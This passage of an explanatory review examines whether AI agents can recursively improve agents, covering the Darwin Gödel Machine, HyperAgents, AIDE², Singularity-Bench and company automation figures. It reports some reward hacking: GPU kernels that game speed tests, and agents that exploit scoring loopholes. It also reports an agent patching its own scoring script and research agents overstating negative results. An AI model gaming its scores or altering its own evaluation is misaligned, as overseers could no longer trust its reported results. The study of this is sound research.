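With GPT-5.4 at medium and extra-high effort, the gain was only 2.3 points, compared with 7.3 at the setting used for tuning. Lin and colleagues attribute this partly to step and time limits that suited the original setting. All these tests reused the 89 tuning tasks, so some of the gain with other models may come from lessons specific to those tasks. Even so, the harness didn't depend on GPT-5.4 the way GPT-6.1 Sol's harness depended on a model that reported its results accurately.

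## Do improved agents become better at improving agents?

Most of the tests described so far cover one generation, because the built agent never has to build another agent. Opus 4.7's best software agent, for example, is only asked to fix bugs. A test of recursive self-improvement has to use the improved agent as the builder and check whether it builds better agents than the previous builder did.

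Three studies come closest to testing whether improved agents become better at improving agents. One found clear signs that a builder had improved, though it had started out very poor. None established that improvement speeds up from round to round.

### A simple model of repeated improvement

Suppose the first round of improvement raises an agent's score by *g* points, and each later round gains *r* times as much as the one before. After *n* rounds, the total gain is

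$$g + rg + r^2g + \dots + r^{n-1}g = g\,\frac{1-r^n}{1-r} \qquad (r \neq 1)$$

If *r* is below 1, this total approaches a limit of *g*/(1 − *r*). With *g* = 10 points and *r* = 0.5, the rounds add 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points, and the total approaches 20. If *r* is exactly 1, every round adds another 10 points. If *r* is 1.5, the rounds add 10, 15, 22.5 and 33.75 points, which is the runaway growth people usually mean by recursive self-improvement.

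No benchmark with a maximum score can show unlimited growth. An agent that starts at 40% and gains 10 points every round (*r* = 1) reaches 100% after six rounds, and the gains then stop whether or not the builder is still getting better. The last few points are also often the hardest to gain. Shrinking gains could therefore mean that the builder has stopped improving or that scores are close to the maximum.

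The best score can keep rising even if the builder never improves, because the best of 100 drafts will usually beat the best of 20, though the gains shrink as the search goes on. To tell whether a builder is better or only searched longer, researchers have to give two builders the same starting agent and the same budget and compare the agents they produce.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, had coding agents rewrite their own code. The name refers to the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible for a practical agent, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change on a coding benchmark instead. It starts with a single agent that has two tools, a command line and a file editor, and then repeats four steps:

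1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of earlier agents. The choice favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent in the archive has some chance.
2. A language model reads the logs of the parent's test runs and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks, and more if it does well. It joins the archive if it can still edit code.

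The language model stays the same, so only the harness improves. Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gain on the full benchmark is about a third smaller, probably because of some overfitting. The agents' new features included more precise file editing and a routine that makes several attempts at a task and has a model pick the best.

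The archive lets the system recover from bad edits. In the lineage of the best SWE-bench agent, the score twice fell below the parent's before later edits raised it to a new high. A version that kept only the latest agent did worse because one bad edit made all the later ones harder.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent made every edit, however good its descendants became. That version's gains came early and tapered off quickly, while the full system kept improving. This suggests that the improved agents were also better at building agents.

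That comparison gives the two versions the same number of rounds but does not control for computing. An agent that makes several attempts at a coding task may also do so when it edits itself, so part of its advantage as a builder could come from using the model more. Zhang and colleagues also did not measure building ability separately. They assume that an agent with a higher coding score is better at self-modification, because self-modification is a coding task. This is reasonable, but an agent could raise its score with a feature that is useless for editing agents. They leave open whether a longer run would keep raising the score, and a single SWE-bench run already takes about two weeks. The results show continued gains but no sign that the gains were growing.

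The Huxley-Gödel Machine, also from 2025, rates an agent by the combined performance of all its descendants, according to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026). It therefore doesn't assume that a high-scoring agent is good at building other agents. For example, an agent that scores 30% but whose descendants reach 45% would rate as a better parent than one that scores 40% but whose descendants stay at 38%.

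### HyperAgents: an editable builder

The link between doing a task well and building agents well is weaker outside coding. An agent that gets better at reviewing research papers doesn't get better at rewriting its own code as a result. The Darwin Gödel Machine also uses a fixed, human-written prompt to propose each new feature. In the SWE-bench version, this prompt includes the official tests for a task the agent attempted. The prompt is meant to produce general improvements, but some of the 30-point gain might depend on having those tests.

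*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) made the improvement procedure editable. Its method, HyperAgents, was one of the three in the game experiments described earlier. A *hyperagent* is one program with two parts, a task agent that does the work and a builder that can edit the program, including its own code. The language models, tasks, scoring and rule for choosing parents stay fixed.

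In the main experiment, a hyperagent worked on two jobs at once for 100 rounds. One was to predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. The other was to write a reward function, the formula that gives a simulated four-legged robot points during training. The hyperagent practised on rewards for walking forward and then had to write one that raised the robot's body as high as possible. The table gives the median test score over five runs:

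| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| HyperAgents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| HyperAgents with the original builder throughout | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| HyperAgents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted to these jobs by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |

The third row controls for extra search. That version also keeps an archive and runs for 100 rounds, but the original builder makes every edit. The full method beat it on both jobs by more than chance would explain. The full method's lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine could be chance. In coding, where the Darwin Gödel Machine has a natural advantage, the two improved by similar amounts.

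The starting agent's score of 0.0 makes the gain in paper review look bigger than it is. The agent's answers were not in the required format, so the scorer counted them all as wrong. Tossing a coin would get about half the decisions right, so the improvement over guessing is about 0.21. An AI reviewer from an earlier project scored 0.630 on the same papers.

### Testing the builder separately

Zhang and colleagues then measured the builder on its own, with a score they call *improvement@k*, or imp@*k*:

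$$\text{imp@}k = \text{Score}(A_{\text{best}}) - \text{Score}(A_{\text{start}})$$

The builder gets a starting agent and may produce up to *k* new ones, but it may not change itself during the test. The agent with the best validation score becomes $A_{\text{best}}$, and it and the starting agent are then scored on separate test tasks. This measure is close to the lift in VeRO, but it is meant to compare an early builder with a later version of itself.

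The builders had to make agents for a task that was new to them, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems with one of four marks. Builders from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine had a median imp@50 of zero, so what they had learned did not carry over to this task. Hyperagents from the earlier runs reached 0.630.

That comparison transferred the whole hyperagent, so the improved task agent might have been responsible for the gain. A revised version of the paper, dated November 2026, separates the two parts:

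| What the researchers transferred | Gain in each of five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Builder only | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Both parts | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 | 0.63 |

This is the best evidence in any of the three studies that a builder can become better at building. All five runs with the improved builder beat all five with the original. If the two builders were equally good, that would happen by chance once in 252 times. The improved builders had written a program for tracking scores across rounds and a memory for storing conclusions. In one stored note, a builder recorded that an earlier agent was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, and planned to combine it with a more balanced one.

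However, the original builder was very weak. Its only instruction was to modify any part of the code in a certain folder, with no mention of raising a score. The starting grader again scored zero because of its output format, and the original builder usually failed to fix this in 50 attempts. Picking one of the four marks at random would score 0.25, and a plain call to the same model in the right format would probably do much better. Much of the 0.62 may therefore come from noticing the broken format. A good coding agent such as Claude Code would probably notice it at once, and the experiment doesn't show that such a builder could improve itself by nearly as much.

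The budget was again measured in rounds. A builder with a memory and a score tracker may read and write more text in each round, so the improved builders could have used more computation than the original.

### Do the gains build on each other?

Zhang and colleagues also let the hyperagents keep editing themselves while they worked on mathematics grading. After 200 rounds, hyperagents that started with the transferred code scored 0.640, compared with 0.610 for those that started from nothing. The difference is small enough to be due to chance, but the earlier learning did help the transferred hyperagents reach a high score sooner.

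The two experiments suggest that the gains were shrinking. Scores reached 0.630 after 50 rounds with the transferred builder frozen, and 0.640 after 200 rounds in which the builder could also improve itself. In the simple model, that looks like *r* well below 1, although the test may have left little room for improvement. ProofAutoGrader, a grader that people designed for this benchmark, scored 0.670.

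In another run, HyperAgents used a transferred builder to improve ProofAutoGrader, raising its score to 0.700. Its accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601. This shows that the method can improve a good agent as well as repair a broken one. But the run didn't test the original builder, so we can't tell how much that builder would have improved ProofAutoGrader.

The next obvious step is to let the system edit the rule for choosing parent agents. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* reports that in early trials the system found rules that beat random choice but not the hand-designed rule. Zhang and colleagues write that their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

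### AIDE²: rewriting a research agent

Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe a system named AIDE², which they built at the company Weco AI. Its built agents are themselves optimisers. Each one receives some code and a way to score it, then edits the code over and over to raise the score. The builder tries to make the agent better at this. A round works as follows:

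1. The builder examines the earlier agents and their grades and proposes a rewrite of the best agent so far.
2. The new agent works on tasks in machine-learning engineering, heuristic algorithms and harness design. It sees a public score for each solution it tries.
3. When its budget for a task runs out, the agent submits one solution, which the system scores on private data.
4. If the average private score beats the previous best, the new agent becomes the version that the builder edits next.

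The grade of an agent *a* on *T* tasks is

$$g(a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{private score}_t(\hat{x}_t)$$

where $\hat{x}_t$ is the solution it submitted for task *t*. The private scores made a difference. Among the rewrites that the system graded and rejected, about a quarter had beaten the best agent on the public scores, so selection on those scores would have favoured many rewrites that did worse on the private data.

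AIDE² also controls compute more tightly than the other two studies. Every agent gets the same dollar budget per task, which has to cover both its model calls and the cost of running its solutions. An agent therefore can't win by spending more, though it can win by wasting less, which Srikanth and colleagues count as a real gain in research efficiency.

In the main run, the builder is always Weco's own production agent, which people developed over two years, running on Claude Opus 4.7. The paper calls the process recursive self-improvement because each accepted rewrite becomes the starting code for the next round, but the improved agents never edit their successors. The main run is therefore a long search by a fixed builder, much like Meta-Harness, and can't show whether better agents are better builders. One of the three task families involves improving harnesses, so the grade partly measures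 building ability, but it combines this with performance on the other two families.

### Seven improvements in eight days

The main run lasted eight days and produced 99 proposals. The system accepted seven of them, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 that Weco's human-built agent scored on the same tasks. In two other complete runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

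The average accepted rewrite raised the grade by 0.011. Srikanth and colleagues treat differences of about 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the normal variation between runs, so one or two of the seven rewrites may have been accepted by chance. The final grade is probably also a little too high, because it is the best of many noisy measurements.

To test for this, Srikanth and colleagues ran the agents on four outside benchmarks that had played no part in the selection. AIDE₀ below is the starting agent, AIDE₄₇ the best after 47 steps and AIDE₈₅ the final one:

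| Benchmark | AIDE₀ | AIDE₄₇ | AIDE₈₅ | Human-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest-style optimisation) | 1536 | 1713 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research, %) | 15.0 | 19.7 | 19.9 | 19.6 |

AIDE₈₅ beat the starting agent on all four benchmarks, which is good evidence that the system found general improvements. Its lead over the human-built agent is less consistent. The two are effectively tied on FML-Bench, and the gap on MLE-Bench is close to the margin of error. AIDE₈₅'s lead on ALE-Bench is large, but even the starting agent did slightly better than the human-built one there. The WeatherBench 2 result is the most surprising, because none of the practice tasks involved weather or physics, but it comes from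 a single task with three runs per agent. Both improved agents found the same kind of fix in every run, while the other two found a comparable one at most once.

On every benchmark, performance improved more from AIDE₀ to AIDE₄₇ than from AIDE₄₇ to AIDE₈₅. On ALE-Bench the two gains were 177 and 77 points, and on MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2, AIDE₈₅ scored slightly lower than AIDE₄₇. The first stretch was a little longer (47 steps against 38), but that explains only a small part of the difference. Shrinking gains are what one would expect from a fixed builder that finds the easy improvements first.

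Much of the improvement seems to come from shorter prompts. AIDE₀ includes every earlier attempt in its prompts, which grow until some runs exceed the model's limit and stop. AIDE₈₅ includes short summaries instead, and by the end of a run its prompts are between 7 and about 50 times smaller, depending on the benchmark. This can leave room for more attempts within a fixed budget. AIDE₈₅ also switches between five styles of solution, while AIDE₀ always refines its current best.

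### Less reward hacking

Srikanth and colleagues also measured reward hacking, which the grade did not include. They asked the agents to write fast GPU kernels and scored each kernel by its speed in isolation. They then put the kernels into the training programs of real models. A kernel counted as reward hacking if it was more than 2% faster in isolation but lost over half of that speedup in training, or crashed there.

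The rate fell from 55% for AIDE₀ to 39% for AIDE₄₇ and 32% for AIDE₈₅. It was 39% for the human-built agent. Each rate covers 38 combinations of kernel and training program, so the three AIDE rates correspond to about 21, 15 and 12 cases. The drop from 21 to 12 is fairly good evidence of a change, but the difference of three cases between AIDE₈₅ and the human-built agent could easily be luck. The measure also doesn't separate agents that game the speed test from agents that write legitimate kernels that happen to work badly in training.

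The system selected agents whose solutions held up on private data, and AIDE₈₅'s prompts include a reminder that a hidden test will decide the score and that robust solutions are better. An agent built to do well on hidden tests might be expected to write kernels that also work elsewhere, which makes the result less surprising. Srikanth and colleagues don't know which rewrites caused the change.

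Another change, a patch in AIDE₈₅, is harder to judge. The scoring script for one practice task had a bug that made every test case fail if any one of them did, and the patch prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the fault when it could have exploited it. But the patch could also raise the agent's grade without making it better at research, and it means the agent's code could affect its own scoring. The agent used this access harmlessly, but the same access would be a serious security hole in a benchmark like Singularity-Bench. The patch doesn't cast doubt on the outside benchmarks, because their tasks are separate.

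### The ignition test

Srikanth and colleagues ran one further experiment, in which an improved agent became the builder. They call it the *ignition test* because they think improvement can accelerate only if the new agents are better at improving agents than the agent that discovered them. They made two sets of three 50-step runs, and every run started by editing AIDE₄₇. The builder was AIDE₄₇ itself in one set and the human-built agent in the other.

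The average final grade was 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ as the builder and 0.782 with the human-built agent. AIDE₄₇ got close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built agent, so it may build faster. Srikanth and colleagues consider the result inconclusive because three runs per builder are too few, and more runs would be too expensive.

The final grades may not distinguish the builders. The main run had also ended at 0.778, so three sets of runs finished within 0.004 of each other. A grade of about 0.778 could be the highest the inner model can reach on these tasks within the budget, in which case a better builder would only reach it sooner.

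The test also compares AIDE₄₇ with the human-built agent, when the question of whether improved agents become better builders calls for a comparison with AIDE₀. The human-built agent is a strong builder that people spent two years developing, so matching it may already be a large advance over AIDE₀. Three more runs with AIDE₀ as the builder would show whether 47 steps of improvement had made the agent any better at building.

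## How far can a score stand in for recursive self-improvement?

Running each improved agent as the next builder is slow and expensive, so researchers often use the score of a single generation of agents as a proxy for recursive self-improvement. Zhou and colleagues go further than most, writing that Claude Opus 5.5 "may have the skills needed to reach the singularity", by which they mean the point where AI agents can take full charge of AI development.

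### The proxy argument

The reasoning that leads from a benchmark score to recursive self-improvement goes roughly like this:

1. Building agents is part of AI development.
2. A better harness makes a model more capable without any retraining.
3. A system that writes good harnesses without human help has therefore automated one part of AI development.
4. If the system can also run in the harness it wrote, it can use its new abilities to improve the next one, and the gains could build on each other.

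There is good evidence that harnesses matter this much. On TerminalBench-2, the scores of agents that all used Claude Opus 4.6 differed by at least 17 points. There is much less evidence that gains build on each other, because improvement continued in the multi-round experiments but did not accelerate. A high score shows that a system has automated part of AI development only if the test covers enough of that work.

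The Meta-Agent Challenge leaves out a lot of it. In the mathematics version, Lu and colleagues make several decisions that a developer would normally have to make or at least influence:

| What the researchers fix | What AI development also requires |
|---|---|
| The goal (an agent that solves AIME problems) | Deciding which abilities are worth improving |
| The metric (the share of correct answers) | Finding a measurement that tracks real usefulness |
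| The weights of the inner model | Training new models |
| The compute (one A100 chip) | Dividing scarce chips between competing projects |
| The deadline (12 hours) | Keeping a project on course for months, or giving it up |

The metric is probably the biggest help. A builder that can score its drafts can *hill-climb*, which means making one change after another and keeping those that raise the score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent can't learn from hill-climbing which hypotheses to test, what evidence would settle a question, or when to start again with a different approach.

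Keeping the model's weights fixed also matters because, as the science results suggest, a harness can't easily supply knowledge that the model lacks. Self-improvement that changed only the harness would therefore probably level off. To keep improving, the system would also have to produce better models.

The proxy still has value despite these objections. Many human engineers also receive a goal, a metric and a deadline from someone else, and their work is a large part of AI development. A system that could do all of that work would change how AI companies operate, even if people still chose the goals.

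### Why use a proxy at all?

One advantage is that anyone with the software can repeat the test when a new model comes out. Grading is also simpler because it only requires checking whether the harness fixes the bug, whereas grading open-ended research takes experts days, and they may disagree.

A benchmark can also give an early warning. Writing a harness needs little hardware, while training a leading model takes enormous amounts of computing. If AI systems automate AI development bit by bit, tasks that need little computing and give quick feedback are a likely starting point. Scores could therefore rise well before there is any effect on the overall pace of progress.

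Companies measure research automation in different ways, so their internal figures are hard to compare. A public benchmark gives every system the same assignment and limits.

The features that make a test repeatable also make it easier for AI systems. Researchers can score a task automatically only if they have specified what success means, and specifying it removes some of the judgement that research requires. A benchmark score could therefore overstate progress towards recursive self-improvement, because systems improve fastest at the kind of work that benchmarks can measure. It could also understate progress, because one malformed message can reduce a capable builder's score to zero, whereas in a company an engineer would notice the fault and restart the job.

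### The six tasks in Singularity-Bench

Zhou and colleagues try to make the proxy more convincing by widening it. Besides the harness task, Singularity-Bench has five tasks from other parts of AI development, and three of them involve training a model:

| Task | What the builder has to do | Score | Human-built baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Design a language model and train it from scratch | Perplexity on hidden documents | OLMo 2 recipe |
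| Mid-training | Train a small existing model further, to prepare it for a fixed round of reinforcement learning | Accuracy after that round | PRISM recipe |
| Post-training | Turn a model into a better coding agent through reinforcement learning | Share of tasks solved | Miles |
| Inference | Write software that serves a model with 320 billion parameters | Simulated income per GPU-hour | SGLang |
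| Harness | Write a harness for a coding agent | Average task score | Claude Code |
| Cluster management | Share 16 GPUs among 28 models | Prompt and complete service | Dynamo |

*Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts tasks and training makes its more successful behaviour more likely. The builder gets 12 hours and four Nvidia GB300 chips for each of the first four tasks, six hours and one chip for the harness, and four hours for the cluster.

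The builder starts with very little code and has no internet access, so it has to write most of the system itself. For post-training, for example, it gets a minimal framework and 655 command-line practice tasks. It has to work out how to run many attempts at once, update the model's weights from the results, and divide the four chips between these two jobs. Half of the score comes from 100 SWE-bench Verified problems that the builder never sees.

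Other benchmarks cover individual layers. PostTrainBench has agents post-train small language models to do better on question-answering tests within a fixed time, and AI4AI-Bench covers the design of training algorithms. Zhou and colleagues credit PostTrainBench with giving agents plenty of design freedom, but object that agents don't have to build the core components themselves. For the proxy argument, the advantage of all these training tasks over a harness benchmark is that they let the builder change a model's weights.

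### Recomputing the Singularity-Index

Zhou and colleagues combine the six results into a *Singularity-Index*. They divide the builder's score on each task by the human-built baseline's score and take the average:

$$I = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6} \frac{\text{builder's score}_t}{\text{baseline's score}_t}$$

For pre-training they turn the fraction upside down, because lower perplexity is better. A failed task counts as zero, and there is no upper limit on any ratio. An index of 1 means that the builder matches the baselines on average. Opus 5.5's index comes out as follows:

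| Task | Opus 5.5 | Baseline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 12.77 | 14.17 | 1.11 |
| Mid-training | 0.319 | 0.175 | 1.82 |
| Post-training | 0.533 | 0.539 | 0.99 |
| Inference | 11.52 | 8.18 | 1.41 |
| Harness | 0.468 | 0.438 | 1.07 |
| Cluster management | 0.510 | 0.460 | 1.11 |

The six ratios add up to 7.51, an average of 1.25. Together they exceed the baselines by 1.51, and mid-training accounts for more than half of that (0.82). Without mid-training, the other five average 1.14.

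The impressive mid-training result has a fairly specific cause. The final score averages three tests, in mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. No builder's model did better than chance on the science questions, so the differences come from the other two tests. According to Zhou and colleagues, the best runs trained the model to answer in the required format and to finish its reasoning within the length limit. More than half of the training text in the PRISM recipe is ordinary web pages and code. An engineer who had adapted PRISM to these tests might have closed much of the gap.

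Something similar may have happened in pre-training. The OLMo 2 baseline reduces its learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the model) only over the last 1.3% of training, while Opus 5.5 did so over the last 40%. That choice suits a 12-hour run, and an expert preparing for one might have made it too. Reaching lower perplexity with about half the baseline's training compute is still an achievement, but it shows only that Opus 5.5 can beat a published recipe under a short deadline, not that it can beat the people who wrote the recipe.

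The index also depends on how one measures each task. A control model that skipped mid-training scored 0.095. Relative to that score, Opus 5.5 gained 0.224 and PRISM gained 0.080, a ratio of 2.8, which would raise the index to 1.41. Language-model training normally minimises the logarithm of perplexity, and using that measure would lower the pre-training ratio from 1.11 to 1.04. None of these choices is obviously wrong, so it makes little sense to read an index of 1.25 as "25% better than people". It is safer to say that Opus 5.5 beat five baselines, one of them by a single bug fix, and tied with the sixth.

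Even that could change with another set of runs. Of the four inference runs that Opus 5.5 ended early, two earned less than SGLang. One of those earned $7.31 per GPU-hour. If it had been the official run, the inference ratio would have been 0.89 and the index 1.17.

### From six tasks to a whole development process

Averaging can hide a serious weakness. GPT-6.1 Sol, working in Codex, has an index of 0.97, near parity, even though its harness reached only 71% of the baseline's score and its cluster software 85%, because strong inference results made up for some of the shortfall. In real AI development, fast serving software doesn't compensate for a failed training run. Six of the 11 builders scored zero on inference, so those six couldn't have completed the whole process even if every other part had gone well.

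The six tasks also don't build on one another. The builder pre-trains one model but prepares a different one for reinforcement learning, and it doesn't put the resulting coding agent into the new harness. Opus 5.5 itself is unchanged at the end. The benchmark therefore tests many of the skills a system would need to build a successor, but doesn't have it build one.

The tasks are also smaller than true recursive self-improvement would require, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge and attribute to limited resources. They still consider the benchmark a valuable proxy for the skills involved, and they invite AI companies to run a larger version. Their main results took about 4,000 hours on GB300 chips. A builder can try several options in a task this small before choosing one, but a developer planning a leading model's main training run may have only one chance and must predict the result from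 much smaller experiments. Success on the benchmark is encouraging evidence of engineering skill, but it doesn't show much about how well a system makes such predictions.

### Research questions without a metric

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI systems on work that nobody had reduced to a score. They took two AI papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but weren't yet public. They gave an agent each paper's main research question and asked it to write a paper good enough for a top conference. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to its model, further credit for GPUs, and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the result as conference reviewers.

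The method is called a *shadow evaluation* because the agent studies the same question as a human study without seeing that study. Since the findings aren't public, the agent can't look them up or remember them from training. The reviewers have spent months on the question, so they can judge the work in much more detail than an ordinary reviewer. Ordinary conference review is also unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

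The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help. Both papers were still clear rejections:

| Criterion | Paper on personas | Paper on TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The agents failed even though their early proposals were close to what the original authors had done. They tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, got negative results, and presented these as substantial findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction afterwards. They asked AI reviewers for feedback dozens of times, and the reviewers raised many of the problems that human experts later found, but the agents mostly responded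 by adding caveats.

They also stopped with hours left and less than half of their model budget spent, even though the instructions encouraged them to use the rest. Opus 5.5 managed its time far better in Singularity-Bench. That may be partly because it is a newer model, but it also had a score to improve. Without a score, an agent has to decide whether its work is good enough, and the agents that stopped early judged this poorly.

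This result calls for caution. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. However, the AI reviewers, which had no approach of their own to favor, never recommended acceptance either. The sample is also only two papers, and an agent that succeeded 78% of the time would still fail twice in a row about 5% of the time. The low grades and detailed logs provide more evidence than the two rejections alone, but they can't show how agents would do on a wide range of questions.

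Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether their choice of harness had caused the failures, and saw nearly all of them again. They have not yet reported results for newer models such as Opus 5, so the best systems of late 2026 may not fail in the same way.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) looks at originality in AI research tasks that do have a metric. For each of 252 combinations of model and task, Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the best of three solutions into one of eight categories, using the code changes and the agent's notes. After a manual check, only three solutions (1.2%) still counted as novel. Most of the solutions combined established techniques. When agents departed from standard methods, they were more likely to exploit a loophole in the scoring than to find a new approach that worked.

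Most human engineering also combines known techniques, so a lack of novelty wouldn't stop AI systems from automating a lot of it. Novelty matters more for whether improvement could continue round after round, because a system that only recombines known techniques may run out of useful combinations, although nobody knows how many there are.

### Measurements from inside AI companies

AI companies can measure how much their own researchers rely on AI, which no outside benchmark can do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks without human help. The estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

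The rates vary widely between kinds of work. The table combines figures from OpenAI's report with two that appear in a Russian news article about it, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

| Kind of work | Success without human help (%) |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79 |
| Answering technical questions | 72 |
| Launching training runs | 35 |
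| Building environments to train and evaluate models | 29 |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25 |

The last row suggests that OpenAI's agents are less reliable at this kind of work than one might expect from Singularity-Bench, where GPT-6.1 Sol wrote inference software that earned 19% more than SGLang. One explanation is that the benchmark offers a clean start and a clear score, while real code has to fit into a large existing system and satisfy its maintainers. Another is luck, since GPT-6.1 Sol beat SGLang in only one of its five solo runs, each at a different reasoning setting.

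OpenAI warns that its rates depend on the tasks researchers delegate as well as on the models, and that those tasks may change as agents improve. The rates will understate progress if researchers start delegating harder work, and overstate it if they learn which tasks agents do well and delegate more of those. A task that looks finished can also contain serious mistakes. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents often need close supervision for this reason, and that they still struggle with research judgement and with planning experiments.

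According to the Russian article, OpenAI's post-training and safety specialists credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although models helped carry them out. Some pre-training researchers had worked out solutions with Codex, and one said that an agent had suggested important ideas. These accounts fit the shadow evaluations fairly well, but the staff were describing their own contributions and may be giving themselves too much credit.

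So far, AI labour has grown much faster than any visible effect on results. The same article reports that the daily running time of the average OpenAI researcher's agents rose about 11-fold, from half an eight-hour workday to 5.7 workdays. On OpenAI's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, leading models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate, which starts in late 2024, is 14 points a year.

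The difference is 17%, and even that may not be a real acceleration, because the two figures cover different periods and use different versions of the index. Any effect could also show up later, since a model released in October reflects research done many months earlier. And progress might have slowed without the agents, in which case they contribute more than the trend shows.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision. Yet in the system card for Opus 5.5, which describes the model's safety testing, the company said it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. Both can be true because the share of work an AI system leads doesn't measure how much time it saves.

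Kirgis and colleagues give one more reason to treat company claims with some caution. In July 2026, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. The claim may be true, but the 81-page system card doesn't mention it, so outsiders have no way of checking it.

### How much would partial automation speed things up?

A simple formula, *Amdahl's law*, helps to explain how AI systems can do a lot of the work without speeding up the whole by much. It comes from computer engineering, where it describes what happens when part of a program runs faster. Suppose AI systems make a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before. The overall speedup is

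$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If AI makes half of the work 100 times as fast, the whole process becomes 1.98 times as fast, because the other half still takes as long as before. If AI does the same for 90% of the work, the process becomes 9.2 times as fast. Doubling the pace requires removing at least half of the total time. Even if Anthropic's 26% were a share of time, and AI reduced that time to zero, the process would become 1.35 times as fast.

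AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the team behind the shadow evaluations, uses this law to argue that bottlenecks could keep progress slow. These could include computing power, data from real-world experiments, and open-ended research itself. The writers expect AI to bring quick gains where success is easy to verify, such as making models cheaper to run, but they don't think this will lead to explosive progress. They acknowledge that the well-known position they already held in this debate could influence their research.

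The law could mislead here in two main ways. First, it assumes that the remaining work stays the same, but people can change how they work when one part takes fewer resources. If agents can run 50 experiments with the resources now needed for one, researchers may need less skill in choosing the right one. Second, more efficient models free up computing power for other experiments, which eases a bottleneck that the essay treats as separate.

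The other problem is that the share of automated work could keep growing. When *s* is very large, going from 0% to 50% automation doubles the pace, and going from 50% to 90% multiplies it by another five. A modest effect today therefore doesn't rule out a large one later, and the last tasks to be automated would matter most. There is good reason to test open-ended research directly, since scores on a harness benchmark could reach the maximum long before anyone knows whether AI systems can do the rest of the work.

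### What should a score change in a safety decision?

Several AI companies have a *safety framework*, a policy that describes which capabilities would require stronger safeguards. These policies often include a threshold for AI research, usually defined by how much of the company's research a model could automate or how much it would speed up progress. Benchmark scores are one kind of evidence a company can use to judge whether a model has reached that threshold.

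An example with invented numbers shows how much a score should count. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its new model can do open-ended AI research. Suppose also that 90% of models with that ability would score high on a meta-agent benchmark, and so would 40% of models without it, because well-specified engineering is easier than research.

- After a high score, the chance rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.36) = 20%.
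- After a low score, it falls to 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.54) = 1.8%.

A high score doubles the estimate, but only to 20%. A low score seems to be stronger evidence, provided the run worked, because a system that can do research should be able to write a harness. If crashes and formatting faults spoiled half of all runs, regardless of the model's ability, the chance after a low score would be about 7%, close to the starting estimate. The chance after a high score would still be 20%, because a broken run can't produce a high score.

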